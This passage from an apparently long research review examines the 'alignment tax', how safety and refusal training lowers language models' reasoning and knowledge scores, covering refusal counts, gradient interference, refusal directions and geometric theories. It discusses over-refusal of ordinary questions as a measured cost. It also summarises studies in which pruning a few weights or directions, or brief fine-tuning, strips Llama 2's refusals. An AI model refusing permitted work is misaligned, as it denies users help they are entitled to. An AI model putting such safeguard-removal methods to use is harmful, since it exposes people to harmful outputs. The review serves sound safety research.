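Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. However, the original edit also cut recall of the new facts at step 400, from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products.

In the product run, further training never brought the old facts back. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product is a clue to its maker (a car model suggests a carmaker), so the common shift stays useful and training does not reverse it.

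Refusal data could be an extreme case of the same thing. Nearly every answer starts with the same few words, so a shift toward those words helps with every example, and nothing in a safety-only dataset penalizes the model for keeping that shift. If so, refusal training would hide many abilities and leave them hidden. This is only a conjecture, because Palit and colleagues studied factual recall in one pretrained model and some much smaller ones, and did not try refusal training or test mathematical reasoning.

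### Tests that can tell the causes apart

The easiest check is to count refusals. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before safety training. Afterwards it refuses 30 and gets 40 of the other 70 right. If the original model got 42 of those same 70 right, it also got 18 of the refused questions right, so refusals account for 18 of the 20 lost points. The comparison has to use the same questions because the refused ones may be unusually hard or come mostly from subjects like chemistry. Somebody also has to read a sample of the replies, since a marking program may not distinguish a refusal from an answer in an unusual format. Counting refusals can't show whether the remaining wrong answers come from erased or hidden knowledge.

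On multiple-choice tests, researchers can avoid both refusals and formatting problems by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Palit and colleagues did something similar when they ranked the answers within A's half. The method doesn't work for a long proof or a computer program, which the model has to write out.

Changing the prompt also takes little effort. Palit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan in which a different prompt restored lost abilities. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so if it brings an ability back, training had not erased it. If the ability doesn't return, that is much weaker evidence of erasure, because some other wording might have worked. The original model should be tested with the new prompt too, in case the prompt makes the test easier. Prompts with worked examples need particular care, since the model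 can learn from them on the spot.

Brief retraining on old examples can reveal knowledge that no prompt brings out. The results are clearest with arbitrary facts like the invented birthdays, which the model can't work out from other examples. Algebra follows general rules, so a model might learn some of it afresh during the retraining. Researchers can allow for this by giving the same examples to a similar model that never had the skill and comparing how fast the two improve. They should also repeat the safety tests, because if the retrained model has also stopped refusing harmful requests, its higher score may only mean that it refuses less often in general.

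Researchers can also train a probe to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum. According to Palit and colleagues, probes have often solved old tasks that a network could no longer solve in its own outputs. This shows that the information is present, though not that the model can still use it. With enough training examples, a probe can also learn part of the task by itself. Probes suit facts better than mathematics, because the solution to a long problem may not be in the activations until the model has worked through the steps.

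Measuring how far the activations have moved is easier but less informative. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes using this distance to classify forgetting automatically. If the activations for an old task have moved beyond a set threshold, the method classifies the knowledge as lost. If they have moved less but the first word of the answer no longer fits the task, it classifies the forgetting as spurious. Wang reports that the method identifies the type correctly 86% to 91% of the time. However, in the collapse that Palit and colleagues studied, the activations for all the old facts shifted together and the facts survived, so a distance threshold could mistake such a shift for erasure.

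### What the alignment-tax studies checked

The best-known studies of the alignment tax include few of these tests. Huang and colleagues reported only accuracy and harmfulness. They did not count refusals on the reasoning tests, try other prompts, retrain the models on old examples or use probes. These omissions matter because every example in their DirectRefusal set contains the same short thought about not answering. If s1.1-32B began to repeat that thought when it saw ordinary mathematics problems, refusals could account for much of its loss. Refusals would explain the whole fall on MATH-500 only if the model refused about 47% of the problems it could previously solve. It could also have answered after too little reasoning, or lost some of its mathematical ability.

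A sample conversation from Huang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether an ability is erased, hidden or refused. They asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word beginning with f, and it named a suitable verb. After training on SafeChain, the model replied that Spanish had no direct equivalent starting with that letter, but it mentioned a form of the same verb in passing. Huang and colleagues suggest that weaker reasoning may have caused the mistake. But the model could evidently still produce the verb, and safety training may have taught it to avoid giving the verb as its answer.

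*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* goes somewhat further by examining replies and measuring how far the activations moved. It doesn't report a count of refusals or include any retraining or probing tests. Bianchi and colleagues measured overcaution, but on a separate set of 50 prompts chosen to look dangerous, so their figure doesn't show how often the model would refuse an ordinary exam question.

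As a result, nobody can say how much of the largest reported losses is permanent. Remedies are also harder to judge. For example, Llama kept an MMLU score of 53.5% when the researchers trained it on the same refusals with LoRA, but that score may only show that it still answered multiple-choice questions in the expected format.

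## How do safety updates disturb weights that other skills use?

The damage starts with changes to weights that an ability depends on, whether safety training erases the ability or only hides it. How much a change harms the ability depends on whether the safety update conflicts with the ability's gradient, and on how sensitive the ability is to movement in the update's direction.

### What one step does to an old skill

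Take algebra as the old skill, and let Δ be the change that a safety step makes to the weights. If the step is small, the loss on algebra changes by about

g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The vector g is the gradient of algebra's loss. The gradient term, g·Δ, multiplies each entry of g by the change in the corresponding weight and adds up the results. It is positive when the step moves the weights in a direction that raises algebra's loss, which means algebra gets worse. The Hessian, H, measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The curvature term, ½ ΔᵀHΔ, corrects for the change in slope during the step.

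Suppose a model has just two weights. Algebra's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the safety gradient is (1, −2) and the learning rate is 0.1. Training moves against the safety gradient, so the step is

Δ = −0.1 × (1, −2) = (−0.1, 0.2)

and the gradient term is

0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1

The change in the first weight lowers algebra's loss by 0.06, but the change in the second raises it by 0.16, for a net increase of 0.10. This effect is called gradient interference. If the safety gradient had been (1, 2), algebra's loss would have fallen by 0.22, and learning to refuse would have improved the model's algebra.

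Now suppose that algebra's loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The curvature term is

½ × (100 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.2²) = 0.52

so the total rise is about 0.62. Almost all of the curvature cost comes from the first weight, which moved half as far as the second and in the direction that algebra's gradient favored. The gradient describes the slope only at the starting point, and here the step overshoots the bottom of a narrow valley.

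With a learning rate of 0.01, the two terms would be 0.01 and 0.0052. The curvature term shrinks much faster because it depends on the square of the distance. But ten small steps in the same direction end up in the same place as one large step, so a low learning rate protects a skill only if the weights also move less in total.

### Why curvature matters most for well-trained skills

Training on a skill pushes its gradient towards zero. At the bottom of the valley the gradient term vanishes, and every direction is either flat or uphill. In the example, the 0.1 would disappear and the 0.52 would remain. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this reasoning to approximate what a model forgets after long pretraining as

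½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of movement)

In the example, the squared distance is 0.05 and the curvature along the step is 20.8, which again gives a loss increase of 0.52. A step of the same length would raise the loss by only 0.025 if it changed just the second weight, but by 2.5 if it changed just the first. The direction of a safety update can therefore matter as much as its size.

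Watts and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining small models with a method that favors flat regions, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They then fine-tuned a 60-million-weight model on computer code. Its loss on general text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that had learned the code equally well. The advantage grew with more pretraining because the conventional models became more fragile. In a model with about a billion weights, using the method for only a short final stage of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. None of these experiments used a dataset of refusals, and the formula is reliable only close to the starting weights.

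The gradient term may still matter for individual skills. Pretraining minimizes the average loss over all kinds of text, and the average gradient can be near zero even when individual skills have larger gradients that cancel out. If algebra's gradient were (0.6, 0.8) and French's were (−0.6, −0.8), the average would be zero, but a safety step could harm one skill and help the other.

For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers usually estimate only its largest curvatures. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on each of six tasks, three about safety and three about general knowledge. They then trained the model on a second task and measured how much of the first it forgot. The largest curvature after the first task accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting.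 Two of the three safety tasks had much sharper curvature than the knowledge tasks, and the model forgot safety tasks more readily.

That asymmetry is mildly reassuring about the alignment tax. When safety training came second, accuracy on the knowledge task changed by about a point or less in six of the nine pairings. But accuracy on one commonsense test fell 17 points after training on questions about social bias. Accuracy on a yes-or-no test fell from about 61% to between 52% and 54% after two of the safety tasks, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The three safety tasks taught the model to label toxic statements, to answer questions without social bias and to respond gracefully to criticism of unsafe remarks, but none of them was refusal training.

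### Why refusing and algebra share weights

Each layer of a language model uses the same matrices of weights to process every token, whatever the subject. If x is the list of activations entering a matrix, a basic training step on one token changes that matrix by −η · d · xᵀ, where d records how the loss depends on the matrix's output. For another token, with activations x′, the output then changes by

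−η · d · (x·x′)

So a training step on a refusal leaves that matrix's output for an algebra token unchanged only if the dot product of the two activation vectors, x·x′, is zero.

Even a slight overlap between the inputs of two tasks can damage the older skill if training continues long enough. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, analyze a simple linear model with two tasks that depend on entirely separate features of the input. The inputs for the new task contain slight noise in the features that the old task uses. Those features are useless for the new task, so full fine-tuning gradually shrinks their weights to zero and the model loses the old task. If the noise is a tenth as strong as the useful signal, this happens about a hundred times more slowly than the new learning. A real safety run stops long before such a process finishes,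 but the analysis suggests one reason why extra passes through refusal data could keep doing harm after a language model has learned to refuse.

Refusing a harmful request also uses general skills, so only part of the work is specific to safety. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. The model has to understand the request, recognize that fraud is illegal and write a suitable reply.

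Wei and colleagues searched the Llama 2 chat models for weights specific to safety. They scored each weight by estimating how much setting it to zero would change the loss, once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed the 7-billion-weight model's refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. Random guessing would average 37.5%, so the model had lost essentially all the ability those tests measure.

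When Wei and colleagues instead spared any weight that also scored highly on ordinary instructions, removing less than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed above 50%. They found a similar pattern when they removed directions instead of individual weights. A weight matrix is a sum of directions, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, about 2.5%, was enough to break the model's refusals. In one case, the attack success rate under normal use rose from zero to 71% with no loss of general accuracy.

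These experiments show that some weights serve both refusals and general skills, while a small number matter mainly for refusals. Among the top-scoring weights, the two uses overlapped less in the model's MLP layers, which transform each token separately, than in its attention layers, which pass information between tokens. But only the Llama 2 chat models were tested, and the weights that refusals depend on after safety training may not be the ones that the training changes most. Even after Wei and colleagues froze almost half of the weights, those with the highest safety scores, training on 50 ordinary examples still made the model comply with 91% of harmful requests, evidently through changes to the weights that were not frozen.

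### How widely refusal training spreads its changes

If refusals depend on only a few directions, ordinary fine-tuning seems to change far more than it needs to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this by training every weight of a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model on DirectRefusal, the short refusals that caused such large losses in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. They subtracted the old weights from the new and calculated the stable rank of the change in each matrix:

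stable rank = (sum of the squared strengths of all directions) / (squared strength of the strongest direction)

A change with three directions of strengths 10, 1 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of 1.02, because one direction accounts for nearly all of its squared size. Four equally strong directions give a stable rank of 4. In most layers of the DeepSeek model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100, so the strongest direction accounted for 1% to 2.5% of the squared size of the change.

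Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier work in which one or a few directions in a model's activations controlled whether it refused. They also found that rank-one LoRA, which allows a single direction of change per matrix, made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did. The model has three MLP matrices in each of its 48 layers, so this adds up to 144 separate directions, still far fewer than full fine-tuning used.

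Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that the unnecessary directions interfere with weights that reasoning needs. This is plausible, but stable rank doesn't measure the size of a weight change. Doubling every entry of the change would leave its stable rank the same but quadruple the loss increase due to curvature. Stable rank also doesn't show whether reasoning is sensitive to changes in the extra directions. A hundred directions in which the reasoning loss is nearly flat could do less harm than one in which it rises steeply.

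Low-rank changes don't always protect a model, either. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance of safety and ability on a small model that hadn't been trained to reason. In an experiment by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 67.3% to 43.3% after ordinary SFT and then DPO, and to 16.8% with LoRA.

### How training can turn towards sensitive weights

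Safety training that starts in a harmless direction may later damage other skills. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the curvature of the new task's loss can steer training into sensitive directions that it first avoided. They study how ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety, so the existing skill at risk in their work is refusal.

Two weights, a and b, can illustrate the argument. Suppose the old skill is sensitive only to b, with a curvature of 100, and that the new task's loss near the starting point varies as a + 5ab. Both weights start at zero, where the new task's gradient is (1, 0), so the first step doesn't touch b. But changing a also changes the gradient for b. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes like this:

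| Step | a | b | Rise in the old skill's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 3 | −0.325 | 0.15 | 1.125 |

A check on the first step would have found no interference. Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, movement into the sensitive directions early in training grows at least as fast as the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. Doubling the training time then multiplies this minimum damage by 16, which could make a steady process look like a sudden collapse.

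Experiments by Springer and colleagues support part of the theory. In the models they examined, the curvature associated with safe answers was concentrated in a few directions. They also calculated how far fine-tuning on each of seven datasets moved the weights along those directions. With full fine-tuning, the datasets that damaged safety more generally moved the weights further, although one dataset of ordinary instructions was an exception. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. They did not measure the turning itself, because that requires too much computation for models of this size.

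Applying this theory to the alignment tax is an inference. The same math applies when the old skill is algebra and the new one is refusing, but the theory's conditions may not hold. General abilities may depend on many moderately sensitive directions rather than a few very sharp ones, and the knowledge tasks that Ung and colleagues measured had flatter curvature than two of their three safety tasks.

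Some indirect evidence suggests that the directions to avoid shift during safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety step that would affect chosen skills. When they computed the directions to remove only once, at the start of DPO, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.50% on the factual test SimpleQA, no better than the 1.57% it scored without protection. When they recomputed them every five steps, it scored 3.35%, almost the same as before safety training. MMLU scores, however, were about two points higher when they computed the directions only once.

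### Direct measurements of conflict

The most direct test of gradient interference compares the two gradients in the same model. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the first example above, the cosine is −0.45.

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict in individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They calculated one gradient from harmful prompts and another from MMLU questions, and sorted the heads into four equal groups by how strongly the two gradients conflicted. They then trained one group at a time on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives each group's average cosine between the two gradients, converted from their conflict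 scores, and the model's average score on four knowledge and mathematics tests after training that group.

| Heads trained | Llama cosine | Llama score | Qwen cosine | Qwen score | Mistral cosine | Mistral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.1 | – | 76.9 | – | 35.5 |
| Most conflict | −0.26 | 57.3 | −0.14 | 52.8 | −0.22 | 25.6 |
| Second group | −0.04 | 59.4 | −0.02 | 54.8 | −0.02 | 23.6 |
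| Third group | 0.10 | 59.2 | 0.04 | 52.7 | 0.10 | 29.7 |
| Least conflict | 0.34 | 60.5 | 0.18 | 73.8 | 0.32 | 33.1 |

Learning to refuse opposed the MMLU gradient in some heads and agreed with it in others, and the cosine averaged over all heads was slightly above zero in every model. When Cai and colleagues trained the heads with the least conflict, they did the least damage in all three models, although on MMLU itself this choice hurt Llama the most. The rest of the pattern was uneven, and even training the heads whose gradients agreed reduced ability, which the gradient term alone would not predict.

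Cai and colleagues predicted the damage better by combining the gradient conflict with how much MMLU accuracy changed after they switched off a head. That makes sense if the damage depends on how sensitive accuracy is to a head as well as on the direction of the update. But each correlation rests on only four groups, and the experiments changed only one type of matrix in the attention layers. When they based the combined measure on school mathematics problems instead of MMLU, the heads that scored as safest were no longer the best ones to train.

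Cosines measured over a whole model are harder to interpret. In a space with a billion dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 between training gradients and the direction that would undo a model's safety training, even where the two were meaningfully related. That is nearly 200 times what chance would give. A cosine also doesn't measure the lengths of the gradients, which affect the damage.

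Other direct measurements come from attempts to preserve safety while a model learns a user's task. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the task and safety gradients conflicted in a large fraction of training steps. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a persistent conflict, but a quarter of the user's training data was harmful, so the two goals were already opposed. Neither result shows how often refusal training conflicts with unrelated skills such as algebra.

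Fine-tuning can also damage a skill without conflicting gradients. In an experiment from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised a model's attack success rate to 83.0%. Avoiding the training examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety lowered the rate only to 54.2%. The paper concludes that conflict makes the damage worse, but that general drift in the weights is enough to disrupt refusals. This experiment also measured damage to safety, but the curvature of the loss would produce the same pattern for any previously learned skill.

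### Explanations inferred from remedies

Much of the evidence that interference causes the alignment tax is less direct. It comes from experiments in which researchers block the supposed interference and find that the model keeps more of its ability. Sun, Liu and colleagues removed conflicts with the reasoning gradient during safety training. Their 7-billion-weight model scored 93.06% on MATH-500 with this step and 90.60% without it. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 33.73% with the step and 32.53% without it. The differences are about twelve problems on MATH-500 and two on LiveCodeBench, assuming that the LiveCodeBench set has 166 problems, which fits the scores. Their mathematical guarantee also covers only the gradient term, so harm from curvature can still build up with every step.

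Sun, Zhang and colleagues found larger benefits from projection, but they leave diagnosing gradient conflict to future work. Projection removes part of each step, which also makes the step shorter, and a shorter step does less damage whether or not the gradients conflict. In their SFT experiment on Llama, projection raised the IFEval score from 57.1% to 60.3% but lowered the safety score on StrongReject from 97.3% to 94.8%, so some of the benefit may have come from the model learning less from the safety data. Comparing projection with ordinary steps shortened by the same amount would help separate the effect of removing conflict from the effect of taking shorter steps.

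## How do a model's internal representations shift?

Changing a model's weights affects its answers only by changing the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply. Researchers can record those numbers before and after safety training to see how far, and in what direction, training has shifted them for an ordinary question.

### Concepts as directions

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers call this list the hidden state and treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

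Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for French text and (1, 1) for English. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), so the French direction, scaled to a length of 1, is (1, 0). The dot product of a hidden state with that direction measures how French the text is. A hidden state of (2.8, 4) gives 2.8, which is close to the French average of 3. The second number doesn't affect the result because it is multiplied by 0.

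### The refusal direction

The best-known example is the refusal direction described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues found it by taking the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they added it to the model's activations, the model refused harmless instructions, so the direction can cause refusals as well as accompany them. If safety training pushed the activations for an algebra question in the same direction, the model might refuse a problem it could still solve.

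*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarizes two of the later studies that complicate this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can produce refusals. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. If those really are separate, an over-cautious model might refuse a request that it still represents as harmless.

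*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and finds a different direction in activation space for each. The directions for safety refusals were similar to one another, while the directions for refusals caused by a missing ability or an unclear question were further away. But pushing activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

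### Measuring drift on harmless inputs

To measure representation drift, researchers give the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless prompts and compare their hidden states at the same token, often the last one. The simplest measure is the distance between the two states. If a hidden state moves from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the shift is (3, 4), which is a distance of 5.

Distance says nothing about direction. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, also measure displacement along a chosen direction v:

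(h_new − h_old) · v

In the example, the displacement is 3 along the direction (1, 0) but zero along (0.8, −0.6). A concept represented by the second direction would be unaffected, even though the hidden state had moved a long way. In a *Safety Anchor* (2026) experiment, harmful fine-tuning undid a model's safety training but caused less drift than harmless fine-tuning did, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to what the model has lost.

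Zhu and colleagues use a third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of prompts is arranged in the two models after subtracting each model's average hidden state. If training moved every prompt by exactly the same amount, CKA would therefore show no change. This is a serious limitation for studying the alignment tax, because Palit and colleagues found that a shift common to many facts could hide them all. Plain distance would detect such a shift.

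The choice of layer matters too. Zhu and colleagues tried to stop reasoning training from weakening a model's refusals by penalizing displacement along the safety direction in seven of one model's 36 layers. Displacement fell almost to zero in those layers but persisted in others, and the model's safety did not recover. The choice of token also limits what can be observed. A hidden state recorded at the end of a mathematics problem shows how the model has processed the question, but it can't show a disturbance that appears halfway through a long solution.

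### What moves during safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied the shift directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, once with SFT and once with DPO, using a mixture of jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts. For each layer, they then fitted the formula

h_after ≈ W · h_before + b

where W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix, I, which leaves every vector as it was, and b would be zero. Pan and colleagues split W − I into separate directions and counted how many they needed to account for most of the change.

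After SFT, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then rose to a peak around the 20th layer and fell back to one in the last layer. After DPO, the number kept rising through the last layer. In the later layers, the strongest direction alone accurately predicted whether the model would refuse.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that refusal training spread its weight changes over dozens of directions. They used a different model and measure, so the comparison is loose, but a widely spread change in the weights can apparently produce a fairly concentrated shift in the activations. This makes it more plausible that some abilities that seem lost are only hidden, since one strong shift can change the start of an answer without disturbing much else.

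However, Pan and colleagues did not test for lost ability, and they measured the shift on their own training prompts, not on ordinary mathematics or coding problems. Their count of directions also leaves out b, which would include any shift that was the same for every prompt.

### Larger weight changes, smaller shifts

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* compares changes in weights with drift in hidden states. In most layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did. The researchers also recorded hidden states at the last token of 400 prompts, which included ordinary requests and jailbreak attempts. Compared with full fine-tuning, SFT with LoRA generally moved the hidden states less on ordinary requests, but it moved them more on jailbreaks. A developer would want this pattern, and the LoRA models also kept more of their general ability.

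A single direction of change in a weight matrix shows how this can happen. If the change has strength s, responds to an input pattern p and adds an output pattern u, then for an input x it shifts the output by

s · (p·x) · u

Suppose p and u have length 1. A change of strength 10 shifts the output by 0.1 if p·x is 0.01, while a change of strength 1 shifts it by 0.5 if p·x is 0.5. The first change is ten times as large in the weights but has a fifth of the effect, because p·x is small for ordinary inputs.

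Weight distance is therefore an unreliable measure of how much damage different training methods do. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, possibly because its learning rate was ten times higher, but it produced smaller shifts on ordinary requests. In full fine-tuning, adding general examples to the safety data moved the weights further, yet Llama's MMLU score was far higher than after safety-only training.

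Hidden-state distance does not reliably predict how much a benchmark score will fall. DPO changed both weights and hidden states less than SFT did, but safety-only DPO lowered Llama's MMLU score almost as much as SFT did. If much of that loss came from refusals or answers in the wrong format, a small shift in a direction that strongly affects the output could have caused it.

To explain LoRA's advantage, the researchers compared the input patterns that the safety update responds to most strongly with those that the original weights respond to most strongly. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But they compared only the eight strongest patterns on each side, and a weight matrix has thousands, so low similarity doesn't show that an update leaves every skill unaffected. The hidden states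 are better evidence because they were measured on real requests.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found much more overlap between safety and ability. They trained five Llama and Qwen models on safe answers, then fine-tuned copies on mathematics problems or on harmful answers. The main directions of the safety update overlapped most with those of the mathematics update, and much less with those of the harmful one. Activations for mathematics prompts and harmful prompts also lay in overlapping sets of directions, sometimes with more overlap than between two sets of harmful prompts.

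These results make it harder to believe that safety naturally occupies a part of the model that mathematics doesn't use. They don't rule out a refusal direction, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions in which activations vary most, and a direction that controls refusals could be among them. They also don't directly contradict the LoRA measurements, which compared the safety update with the model's original weights instead of with a later mathematics update.

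### Young's geometric theory

If safety and ability share some directions, how much ability must a model lose to become safer? Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a formula. Let v be the safety direction and c the direction in which a small shift improves some capability fastest, both with length 1. If training shifts the activations by δ, the gains in safety and capability are

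ΔS = v·δ and ΔC = c·δ

The shift can be no longer than a budget, B, which stands in for the KL penalty that some training methods use to keep a model close to its original behavior. If α is the angle between v and c, the greatest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

Young calls this curve the frontier. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and the angle α is 120 degrees, so the two directions partly conflict. Then cos α is −0.5 and sin α is about 0.87.

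| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| +0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving straight along the safety direction gives the largest safety gain, 1, but lowers capability by 0.5. A shift that holds capability fixed still gains 0.87 of safety, so the entire capability loss comes from gaining the last 0.13. A different shift can raise both safety and capability by 0.5. In this theory, most of the loss comes from training that shifts activations without accounting for capability. These numbers are distances in activation space, so a capability change of −0.5 doesn't mean the model loses half its test score.

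Young defines the alignment tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the projection of v onto the space spanned by the capability directions. With one capability, τ is cos² α, or 0.25 in the example. If every capability has to stay fixed, the largest safety gain is B · √(1 − τ).

### Problems with the theory

Squaring the cosine discards its sign, so τ is the same whether a capability conflicts with safety or supports it. At 60 degrees, cos α is +0.5 and τ is again 0.25, but now the shift that makes the model safest also raises capability by 0.5.

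At an angle of zero, τ is 1 and the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young nevertheless describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off, in which nearly every gain in safety brings an equal loss in capability. The formula gives that trade-off at 180 degrees, where τ is also 1. The tax rate correctly gives how much safety is available if capability must not change. At an angle of zero, no safety gain is possible under that condition, but a developer would have no reason to prevent capability from improving. Elsewhere in the paper, Young allows for a "negative tax", where better capability helps safety.

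The theory also assumes that safety and capability are linear and that the shift is small. It captures only the first-order effect of a shift, as the gradient term does for a weight change, and omits curvature, which may cause most of the harm to a well-trained skill.

Another problem is that Young uses a single average shift for all prompts. Developers want a large shift on harmful requests and none on algebra, and the LoRA measurements suggest that training can partly achieve this. If training didn't shift the activations for algebra questions at all, the model would lose no algebra ability, whatever the angle between v and c. The angle matters most when training shifts the activations for every kind of prompt in the same way, as it might if the model learned a very crude habit of refusing.

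Young's paper includes no new experiments. Young shows that the theory is consistent with several earlier results, including the large losses in reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues reported, but accepts that these results don't count as evidence for it, because many other theories would also fit them.

### Trying the formula on measured angles

Zhu and colleagues measured angles that can be used in Young's formula. In Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, they derived a safety direction from the difference between refusing and complying, and a reasoning direction from the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. They studied reasoning training that weakens safety, but the angle between the directions is the same whichever training comes second. The cosines in the table are theirs, and the other columns follow from the formula with a budget of 1.

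| Where measured | Cosine | τ | Capability change at largest safety gain | Safety gain with capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, first layer | +0.47 | 0.22 | +0.47 | 0.88 |
| Both models, average over key safety layers | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| 7B, 25th of 28 layers | −0.47 | 0.22 | −0.47 | 0.88 |
| 7B, 27th of 28 layers | −0.75 | 0.56 | −0.75 | 0.66 |

The first and third rows have the same tax rate, although reasoning supports safety in one and conflicts with it in the other. The second row covers the layers where reasoning training had disturbed the representations of harmful prompts most, compared with those of harmless ones. The conflict between safety and reasoning in these layers is so mild that a well-chosen shift could make the model almost as safe as possible without weakening its reasoning.

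These angles are rough estimates. The correct solutions came from reference answers, while the models wrote the incorrect ones, so the reasoning direction may partly reflect a difference in writing style. The safety direction depends on one fixed refusal message. Zhu and colleagues also adjusted the cosines for how activations normally vary, but they estimated that variation from only 600 prompts, which is too few to describe a space with thousands of dimensions well.

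Steering experiments, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it runs, offer some indirect support for Young's approach. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) compares two steering methods and links the greater loss of ability under one to its greater overlap with directions that matter for capability. But it calls these geometric measurements "informative but not decisive", because a method could do well on them and still fail in practice.

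To test this properly, researchers would measure the angles before safety training, use them to predict which skills will suffer most, then train the model and compare the predictions with the actual losses. They would also need to count refusals.

### Would a larger model pay less?

Young's theory makes a prediction about model size. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so even unrelated concepts have to overlap slightly. In a wider model, with more numbers in each hidden state, there is more room and less accidental overlap. If the unrelated directions are random, the tax rate is roughly

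τ ≈ τ₀ + m / d

where d is the width of the model, m is the number of capabilities with no real connection to safety, and τ₀ is the overlap due to genuine connections. With 100 unrelated capabilities, the accidental part is about 0.05 at a width of 2,048 and 0.02 at 4,096. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the width, it doesn't shrink at all.

Young expects τ₀ to remain no matter how large the model gets. For example, persuasive writing may draw on the same skills as manipulation, and a good understanding of chemistry includes knowledge that could help someone make a dangerous compound.

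Accidental overlap would reduce the safety gain only slightly, even in a fairly small model. With a τ of 0.05, a model could hold all 100 capabilities fixed and still get about 97.5% of the largest safety gain. So if the theory is right, crowding alone can't explain why some models' test scores fall by half, unless the training uses its budget very badly.

Young suggests testing the prediction by measuring each task's tax rate in models of several sizes. If the rate falls towards zero as width increases, the overlap is accidental, and if it levels off above zero, the connection is real. The models would need the same training data, or differences in what they had learned could look like effects of size. Comparing how much ability the models actually lose would also require safety training that made them equally safe.

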